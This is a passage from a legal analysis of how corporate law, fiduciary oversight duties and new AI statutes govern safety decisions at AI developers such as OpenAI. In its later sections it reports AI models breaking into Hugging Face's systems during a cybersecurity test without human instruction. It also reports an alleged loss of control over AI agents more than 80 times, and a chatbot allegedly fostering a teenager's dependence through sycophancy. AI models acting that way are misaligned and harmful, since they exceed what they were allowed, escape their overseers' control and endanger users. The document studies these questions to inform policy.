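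The agreements also do not name anyone to decide whether a question falls under the rule, so the company's directors will decide first. The committee can probably bring a question under the rule by taking it up, since the rule automatically covers the committee's own decisions. If someone sued, a court would make the final decision. Until then, a board could split a release into two decisions, first judging whether the model is safe enough by considering only the mission, and then choosing the launch date as an ordinary business matter. It would be unclear which of the two covers a further ninety days of testing.

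### The rule in the delay case

Suppose the company in the delay case had OpenAI's rule and its directors treated the delay as a safety issue. Waiting would reduce the expected harm to outsiders by $3.5 billion, and the directors could not weigh the shareholders' $2 billion against that, so on these figures they would have to wait. They would not need a commercial reason to wait, as an ordinary board would. They also could not give outsiders' losses less weight to favour shareholders, as the board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could.

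The rule also makes disagreement about the probabilities less important. When shareholders' costs count, waiting is better if it lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points, as the safety staff estimate, but release is better if the reduction is only 0.3 points, as the executives estimate. Under the mission-only rule, waiting is better even on the executives' estimate, because it spares outsiders an expected $1.5 billion.

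Directors who want to release immediately can still appeal to the mission. They can count the benefits to users, although a hundred million people would each have to gain $35 from having the model sooner to match the $3.5 billion. They can argue that a careless rival will otherwise take the lead, and they might also claim that the $2 billion would pay for research to make later models safer. The rule bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it does not plainly bar them from considering the company's need for money. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes how "mission and commercial success advance together", and a director who accepts this view could again count most of the $2 billion in favor of release.

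Read literally, the rule also has no obvious stopping point. Suppose a second delay of ninety days would lower the chance of disaster from 0.3% to 0.29%. The delay would be worth $50 million to outsiders and would cost shareholders $2 billion, forty times as much. Directors forbidden to consider that cost would have to wait again, and perhaps again after that. Only the benefits to users, or to the mission in some other way, could ever justify releasing the model. The rule therefore depends on directors weighing those benefits honestly, and the benefits are hard for anyone else to check.

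### Who can enforce the rule

Enforcement starts with the charity's directors. Under the California agreement, they owe fiduciary duties to the charity, its mission and its "public beneficiaries", and they can remove the company's directors. If they neglect those duties, an attorney general can sue them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

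California's attorney general can also enforce the agreement itself in the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The charity must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights. A release does not require notice, so the attorney general might not hear of one before the public does.

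An attorney general's ability to sue over a single bad release is less certain. The California agreement is with the charity and requires the company's charter to include the rule. If the company deleted the rule, that would clearly breach the agreement. But if the company's directors kept the rule and secretly counted profit in one decision, the attorney general would probably have to show that the charity's directors had failed in their own duty by letting it happen. Proving that would take records of what the company's directors considered. Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision, which would supply some of the evidence.

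The state's general authority does not close this gap, because California law uses "public benefit corporation" to mean a kind of charity, and the attorney general's supervision of those charities does not automatically cover a Delaware business with the same label. Shareholders could sue the company's directors for breaking its charter, but most shareholders would have gained from the early release. The Foundation is also a shareholder, but if it sued, its directors would mostly be suing themselves.

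Members of the public can do little more than ask the attorney general to act. Before the restructuring, a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation urged California's attorney general to sue OpenAI and transfer its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. The attorney general negotiated instead, and the petitioners could not force a lawsuit.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in August 2024 to enforce its charitable purpose as a donor. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the charity, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that the gifts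 had come without conditions and that only a commercial company could raise enough money to compete with Google.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed both claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the first claim, Local News Matters explained. Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the verdict depended on a question of fact.

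The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or how far a charity may use a profit-making company to pursue its aims. The case also did not test the mission-only rule, which OpenAI adopted more than a year after Musk sued.

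The verdict shows a practical weakness in private enforcement. It implies that Musk knew enough to sue by August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Charities drift from their purpose in small steps, so a donor who sues after the first step has little harm to point to, but may miss the filing deadline by waiting for better evidence. California's attorney general has longer, because state law allows ten years for suits to enforce a charitable trust.

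### Directors who sit on both boards

Since private suits are difficult and the attorneys general see only part of what happens, the rule depends heavily on the charity's directors. Nine of the eleven also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second separate director.

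OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". Two boards that disagreed about everything could paralyse the company, and directors who attend its meetings know more about its models than outsiders would. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but worries about the shared directors. She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The agreement requires the shared directors to take annual training on their separate duties, some of it given by the company's own compliance officer.

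On paper, the mission-only rule removes much of the conflict, because a director who sits on both boards has to serve the mission on safety questions in either role. The conflict remains when the director decides whether something is a safety question, since that decision determines whether profit can be considered. Directors' outside interests make the conflict worse. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

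The charity itself has a financial reason to favour speed. If it owned 26% of the company in the delay case, its share of the $2 billion cost of waiting would be $520 million, or about $340 million after allowing for the lower risk of a disaster. It could have spent that money on good causes. OpenAI's Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions about releases. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule seems to exclude its financial interest too, but its directors may find charitable money harder to ignore than an investor's dividend.

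Shareholders also have some power over the company's directors, since a two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it, so such a removal is unlikely for now. It will become more likely if new share sales shrink the Foundation's stake.

### Whether the rule has changed in 2026

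The rule was still in the company's charter in September 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) reported no known amendments to the charter since the restructuring. But OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from a published statement of its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits, said in Fortune (2026) that the changes signalled that OpenAI was prioritising profit over safety. Jesse Fried thought the missing word would matter little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

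Fried expects more pressure on the agreement when OpenAI sells shares to the public. If investors will not pay enough for a company with this structure, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement. The Foundation could also give up the special shares that carry its right to appoint directors. The agreement leaves that choice to the Foundation's board, most of whose members would be on both sides of the negotiation.

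### Decisions that never reach the directors

The rule covers the company's directors and the safety committee, but officers and staff make most decisions about models. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman, the chief executive, is also a director, and neither agreement makes clear whether the rule covers his decisions as chief executive.

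The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a limit of the mission-only rule, which governs what directors may consider and so has no effect on decisions that nobody brings to them. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a test of its models but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The campaign rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, but there is no public evidence that any director knew of these decisions, let alone weighed profit in making them.

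California's attorney general sued the Foundation and the company over the attack in November 2026 under the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which also apply to companies with no charitable mission. The state can win under those laws without proving what any director was thinking. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

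## The board's duty to watch for safety risks

The duty of oversight covers some decisions that OpenAI's mission-only rule does not. Directors of every Delaware corporation owe this duty, whatever their charter requires. They must try in good faith to learn about the main risks in the company's business, and they must not ignore warnings. But the duty concerns what a board knows much more than what it decides, so directors who study a danger and then accept it have usually complied.

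### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued its directors for failing to notice. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. Its chancellor, William Allen, wrote that a board must make sure the company has a system for reporting problems. But he also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

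The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways to breach it. Directors can completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a clear warning, which lawyers call a red flag. Either is bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect the directors. AmSouth, the bank in *Stone*, had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its shareholders still lost the case because the board had approved a compliance programme and received regular reports on it.

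### Contaminated ice cream at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, sold almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products spread listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. The company recalled everything it made, laid off more than a third of its staff and ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment on terms that hurt existing shareholders, one of whom sued.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, much of the evidence came from the board's own minutes (Strine, 2019). Tests for listeria had come back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but the minutes record no discussion of them. In September 2014, the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on safety reports. They first discussed listeria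 two days after the first recall.

The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and hired auditors, that the government inspected its plants, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, answered that this showed only that managers had followed some of the rules. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, and the board had made no effort of its own to monitor it. The court let the suit go ahead. Because there had been no trial, it had to assume that the shareholder's allegations were true.

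An AI company that earns most of its money from a few models resembles Blue Bell in this respect. If its directors saw every model's sales forecast but had no system for learning about failed safety tests, a shareholder could make the same argument. The larger developers have mostly protected themselves against that argument by adopting safety policies and setting up committees. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose when they must concede that a board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors.

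### Boeing before and after the first crash

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor kept pushing the nose down. Pension funds that owned Boeing shares sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claims.

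According to the funds' allegations, which the court again had to accept for the time being, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the first crash. It did not discuss safety regularly and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. Managers' reports to the board dealt mainly with production and money.

After the first crash, the directors waited more than three weeks to discuss it as a group, and did so on an optional phone call. In December they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the official ones had finished. They created a permanent safety committee only in August 2019, five months after the second crash. The court held that the funds had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, since the board had no system for monitoring safety and then treated a fatal crash mainly as a public relations problem.

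The two sides settled within two months. OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reports that the directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million and that the directors paid nothing. They admitted no wrongdoing, and up to $29.7 million of the money was for the shareholders' lawyers, according to Carrier Management (2021). That left Boeing with at least $207.8 million, about 1% of the more than $20 billion the crashes cost it. As in any derivative suit, the money went to the company, so the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

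Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the funds, called this the largest cash settlement of a *Caremark* claim in Delaware's courts. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety, separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, publish yearly safety reports, and keep an ombudsperson for at least five years to hear employees' concerns. A judge approved the terms in February 2022. Less than two years later, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The reforms had not fixed Boeing's manufacturing problems, though one accident can't show that they were useless.

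### Officers' duty of oversight

The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) warns that the duty of oversight binds officers personally as well as directors. The Court of Chancery first held this clearly in January 2023, in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The court ruled that officers must gather information about the areas they run, and must act on red flags or report them to a superior. Officers are normally responsible only for their own areas, but they may also need to report a sufficiently serious warning about another department. In March the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the complaints with new policies and training.

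An AI company's head of research could be liable for deliberately not telling the chief executive that a model had failed a test for help with biological weapons, even if the board had an excellent reporting system.

To sue that officer, shareholders would still have to show that the board could not fairly make the decision itself. In the Blue Bell case, the shareholder had to show that at least eight directors could not fairly judge whether to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse. The lower court counted seven and dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court added an eighth, W.J. Rankin, who owed his 28-year career to the Kruse family and had a college building named in his honour after the family led a campaign that raised over $450,000. A more independent board would have made the suit harder to bring. Choosing directors with no ties to the executives improves supervision at an AI company, but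 it also makes it harder for shareholders to sue those executives.

### Proving bad faith

Even very bad monitoring does not by itself make directors liable. General Motors sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that killed customers, and shareholders brought an oversight claim. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2015 because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders were essentially complaining that the system should have been better.

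The same limit applies when companies use AI to monitor their systems. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) points out that such software filters the signals people see, so a board may receive no red flag because the model missed the risk. Delaware law has never imposed liability merely for failing to detect a risk. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, law professor Michael Siebecker proposes changing this by requiring directors of large companies to use good monitoring tools that are reasonably available, or have a sound reason not to. Directors who made an honest effort and documented it would not be liable. Courts have not adopted this standard, and it would still let a board accept a risk that the tools had found.

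Shareholders also need evidence before they can sue. Delaware lets them inspect a company's "books and records" if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The Boeing plaintiffs obtained more than 630,000 pages this way, including directors' emails. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to a list of formal documents. The list includes minutes of board and committee meetings and materials directors received in connection with a decision, but generally not emails. A court can order more only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has no minutes or the shareholder shows a compelling need.

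Shareholders could still bring a case like Blue Bell's after this change, because the evidence is minutes that never mention safety. But it is now harder to prove that someone ignored a warning. If a safety team emails its objection to the chief technology officer, who releases the model without telling the board, the objection appears in none of the listed documents. A shareholder would have to learn of it from a journalist, a whistleblower or another lawsuit.

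### Business risk and breaking the law

Delaware's courts are much stricter with directors who ignore the law than with directors who misjudge a danger. When Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, shareholders argued that its board had missed obvious signs of trouble in the housing market. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2009 because the business judgment rule protects directors even when the business risks they take lead to losses.

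In 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Massey had a long record of violating mine-safety rules, and its managers treated the regulators as opponents. In 2011, Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, thought the shareholders had a plausible claim. The duty of loyalty forbids breaking the law for profit, even when the fines cost less than compliance.

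The case closest to AI is probably the suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers hid malicious code in one of its products, which as many as 18,000 customers then installed. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, although the business depended on customers trusting its software. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022 because the directors had assigned cybersecurity to committees and the company had not broken any law that required it to protect itself better. The court left open whether a failure to monitor a pure business risk could ever be bad enough to count as disloyalty.

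By this reasoning, releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster resembles Citigroup's risky mortgage investments more than Massey's violations of mine safety law, unless some law forbids the release. Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety regulation, so neither case settles what a board must do when a danger is central to the business but few laws address it.

### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

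Three recent laws give the boards of large AI developers specific requirements to monitor: California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act. The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The table shows the status of each law in early December 2026.

| | In force | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
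|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

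None of these laws prohibits a company from releasing a model above a set level of danger. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill banning any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

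The EU's code of practice comes nearest to a ban. It is a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to make a senior body, such as a committee of the board, responsible for overseeing those risks. Each company defines "acceptable" itself, within limits that the EU's AI Office can question.

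SB 53 affects directors mainly because it requires a company to follow its own published framework. If the company in the delay case had promised in its framework to complete the ninety days of tests before any release, an early release would violate California law. The fine would be at most $1 million, while shareholders would gain $1.3 billion, but the directors still could not choose to break the law and pay the fine, just as Massey's directors could not. A board that knowingly approved the violation would be disloyal, and its members could owe damages for any resulting loss.

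The board could avoid this by amending the framework first, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. A company can also promise little to begin with. Directors who want to limit their liability therefore have a reason to prefer a vague framework. Montagnani and Passador (2026) discuss a related weakness of the EU's rules, which is that duties to document a process can produce oversight that is only for show. They propose a duty of "AI due care" that would also require directors to understand the technology.

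### Whether harm to users is a central risk

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that ordinary injury lawsuits could partly substitute for a safety statute. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that when a court finds a product feature unreasonably dangerous, the company faces a legal liability that its board cannot dismiss as an ordinary business risk. Consumer safety then becomes mission critical, and the directors must monitor it as Blue Bell's directors should have monitored listeria.

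Gadinis's main example is *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs, such as endless scrolling, that had harmed a teenage user. The jury awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. These sums were small for both companies, but thousands of similar claims were pending.

As an example from the AI industry, Gadinis cites *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. They allege that features of GPT-4o, including its memory, its humanlike manner and its habit of agreeing with users, made their son dependent on it. They also allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor. Gadinis sees the same pattern of ignored warnings here as at Blue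 Bell.

OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT, whose terms forbid people under 18 to use it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had urged Raine more than a hundred times to seek help, that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years, and that GPT-4o had passed mental-health testing before its release.

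The parents are suing over their son's death under product liability and negligence law, and any damages would go to them. Gadinis's description of the suit as extending the McDonald's ruling to OpenAI's officers and investors is therefore a stretch. A shareholder would have to bring the oversight claim separately and show that the testing dispute reached the directors or that the directors had no system for learning of it. A win for the parents would still affect later fiduciary claims, because directors at every AI company would find it hard to claim that they did not know of the danger.

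A warning that managers considered and answered is also weaker evidence of bad faith than one they ignored. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence. Safety staff wanted to tell the authorities, but the company's leaders closed the account instead, because the threat did not meet their internal standard of being credible and imminent. The user later carried out a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, and seven lawsuits followed. The leaders may have made a terrible mistake, but they had a rule and applied it, and a court would treat that as evidence against bad faith.

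Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, agrees that lawsuits by injured people can serve as red flags. Petrin quotes a question that John Coates, a Harvard law professor, asked after the verdict against Meta and YouTube: "What do the Meta and Alphabet boards of directors do with this fact?" But Petrin is more cautious about whether claims against directors would succeed, because Delaware's courts have not yet applied the duty of oversight to AI and the bad-faith standard still protects nearly all directors who make some effort. The *Marchand* decision may make claims easier where AI is central to a company's business. AI can also weaken such claims, since a model's behaviour is hard to predict and directors are not at fault for missing what they could not have foreseen.

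Petrin reads the existing cases better, because Gadinis's argument depends on a Delaware court treating the risk of injury verdicts as a legal risk rather than a business one. The two scholars largely agree that the duty will be strongest after a harm has happened and someone has won a lawsuit over it. The duty could therefore help with chatbots that encourage self-harm, because the same injury can recur and each case gives the board more warning. It would help much less with a catastrophe that had never happened before.

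### The duty of oversight in the delay case

The directors in the delay case would probably not be liable. The safety staff's report reached them, so they had a working reporting system. They read and discussed it, so they did not ignore a warning. No law required the ninety-day delay, and releasing left shareholders an expected $1.3 billion better off. A court would treat the release as a business risk that the board understood and chose to take, even though outsiders bore most of that risk.

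If the directors had never arranged to hear about safety tests, a shareholder could rely on *Marchand*. If an earlier model had caused a smaller disaster of the same kind and the board had declined to discuss it, the Boeing case would be the closest precedent. A board can avoid both problems by meeting to discuss the safety report and keeping proper minutes, which takes an afternoon and need not delay the release.

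The meeting could still affect the decision to release. Some executives rush a model out because nobody has made them look at the evidence, and a director who sees a written estimate of a 1% chance of disaster may hesitate. The duty of oversight is therefore more useful against neglect than against a deliberate choice to put commercial interests ahead of safety.

Damages are a weak threat in either case. There is a 99% chance that the early release causes no disaster, and the company then has no disaster losses for a shareholder to recover. If the disaster happens, it bankrupts the company, and any claim against the directors passes to whoever manages the bankruptcy on behalf of creditors. The victims would be among those creditors, so some of the money could reach them. But if the directors' insurers paid as much as Boeing's did, the entire settlement would cover less than 0.05% of the damage.

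## Proposals to make executives personally responsible for safety

Under existing law, executives who approve a dangerous product seldom lose their own money. Boeing's directors, for example, paid nothing after the 737 MAX crashes. Proposals to give executives more to lose take four forms: a statutory duty to the public, a signed certificate before release, a named manager who must take reasonable steps, and criminal liability for an officer who could have prevented a violation.

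### A statutory duty to the public

The AI bill closest to this design is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would give the government half the shares of large AI companies and a matching share of board seats. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), the government's directors could vote only to advance workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. They would have to do so even when this "conflicts with the financial interests of the company". *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill by the think tank American Action Forum, adds that shareholders could not sue these directors for pursuing the five goals, or sue other directors who agreed with them.

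In the delay case, waiting would cost the government $0.65 billion as owner of half the shares, but would spare outsiders at least $2.8 billion. A director who put public safety first would vote to wait, but because the bill does not rank the goals, one who preferred to release could cite solvency or competition. The immunity also removes a reason to neglect the public but does not punish a director who does so anyway.

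### A signed certificate before release

The model for this design is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify, in each quarterly and annual report, that they have read it, know of no important falsehood in it and have evaluated the company's internal controls. Knowingly signing a false certificate can bring up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the signer acted wilfully.

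A signature makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them, so they have reason to question their subordinates before signing. But prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, was acquitted in 2005 even though five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

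In 2024 the California Legislature considered a similar rule for AI in SB 1047. An early draft required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the developer had met the bill's safety requirements, including the ability to shut a model down completely. Legislators later dropped the perjury clause, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to a later California Assembly analysis, Newsom wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", but in a framework based on evidence about how AI systems are developing.

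Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, an independent auditor, rather than someone at the company, would certify each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would also check whether the company had given senior staff real power to carry out the framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would also certify reports on whether the framework was adequate. The developer would pay fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the transparency rules.

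*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn’t Introduced Yet*, an essay on a draft federal bill with the same standard, compares the bill to Sarbanes-Oxley and warns that such certificates turn into box-ticking unless the law sets a minimum standard. The test in the *FRONTIER Act* is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the delay case, the model would pass on the first day, because its $20 billion in public benefits exceeds the $5 billion in expected harm. But ninety days of testing would remove $3.5 billion of that harm at a cost of $2 billion. The test doesn't account for this because it compares releasing the model with never releasing it, rather than with releasing it later.

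### A named manager who must take reasonable steps

Since 2016, British banks have had to give their regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take the steps that a person in the job could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament first wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the rule came into force.

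One case closely resembles a rushed AI release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to get enough assurance that the supplier running the system was ready.

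Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI. One identifiable person, and not a committee, would own each consequential decision. This would include earlier decisions that make a release hard to stop, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Someone whose pay and promotion did not depend on the outcome would challenge the decision beforehand. After a serious failure, a public review would ask whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critic alone. (Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.)

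A chief executive in the delay case could do all of that, release the model at once, and still pass the review. The British rule would not help either, because it applies only when the company has broken another rule, and no rule requires the company to wait ninety days.

The "duty of AI due care" belongs partly to this design. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) presents it as a new reading of the existing duty of care, mainly for boards of companies that use AI in matters such as hiring and lending. Directors would have to understand a system well enough to judge whether it fits the company's aims, its ethical commitments and the law, though they would not have to read code. If they could not make that judgment, courts would have less reason to presume that they had exercised any. This would expose directors who approve what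 they don't understand, but the directors in the delay case understood the danger and accepted it.

### Criminal liability for an officer who could prevent a violation

Under US food and drug law, courts can convict an executive who neither took part in an offence nor knew of it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the general manager of a company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although the jury had not convicted the company. The court held that everyone with a responsible share in the forbidden transaction commits the offence.

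*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to the head of a large company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park, who left the problem to subordinates. When the inspectors returned some months later, they still found signs of rodents. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction because the jury could find that he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. Park was fined $250, but the owner and chief operating officer of an Iowa egg company each received three months in prison after its eggs made thousands of people ill in 2010.

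This doctrine applies to a few statutes that protect public health and does not cover AI releases. In October, Sanders (2026) called for the prosecution of AI chief executives "when their products break the law", but most current bills target companies. The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with children or solicit them to harm themselves. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

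Existing hacking law fits poorly because it generally requires intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable at all when, as in the attack on Hugging Face, no human told the model to break in. A rule like the one in *Park* would avoid the question of intent, but it would still require an underlying offence. Senator Sanders has proposed making it an offence to build a banned superintelligence. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, people who violated or evaded the bill's prohibitions could receive up to twenty years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". In the delay case, release is legal, so the chief executive would have committed no crime.

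### Liability for the company and its owners

Another way to put pressure on executives is to make their companies pay more for harm. Strine would at first hold companies strictly liable for harm their AI causes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Companies could later earn a defence by showing with reliable evidence that their systems were safer than human decision-making, but not knowing how a system works would never be an excuse.

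Strine would also stop companies from using subsidiaries to avoid liability. Liability would pass up the chain of ownership until it reached a company with human managers and enough money to pay. If no such company existed, individual investors would owe the rest. This would partly remove the cap on liability that causes the gap in the delay case.

Strine wants a company's board to have a committee devoted to the risks of the company's main business. Boards often give such risks to the audit committee, whose members know accounting and have little time for other work. An AI company's committee could include members who understand model testing. Strine also wants directors to see important systems at work for themselves. The committee would make directors better informed, but it would not add a personal penalty.

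Fines on companies are often too small to replace personal liability. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Representative Lieu's office, describes penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency shutdown order. If releasing a model ninety days early broke such a law, the company would owe at most $180 million at the lower rate, while its shareholders would gain $1.3 billion.

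### Serving two masters

In *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), Easterbrook and Fischel argued that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither". Any decision that hurts one group can be defended as helping the other. This describes the public benefit corporation well, since its directors could justify either choice in the delay case.

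The objection is weaker against a duty whose aims are ranked. Engineers' professional codes put public safety above the client's wishes, and engineers still answer to their clients for everything else. Company directors already pursue profit within the limits of the criminal law. A safety duty could set another such limit if it applied to a narrow class of decisions and someone other than the shareholders could enforce it.

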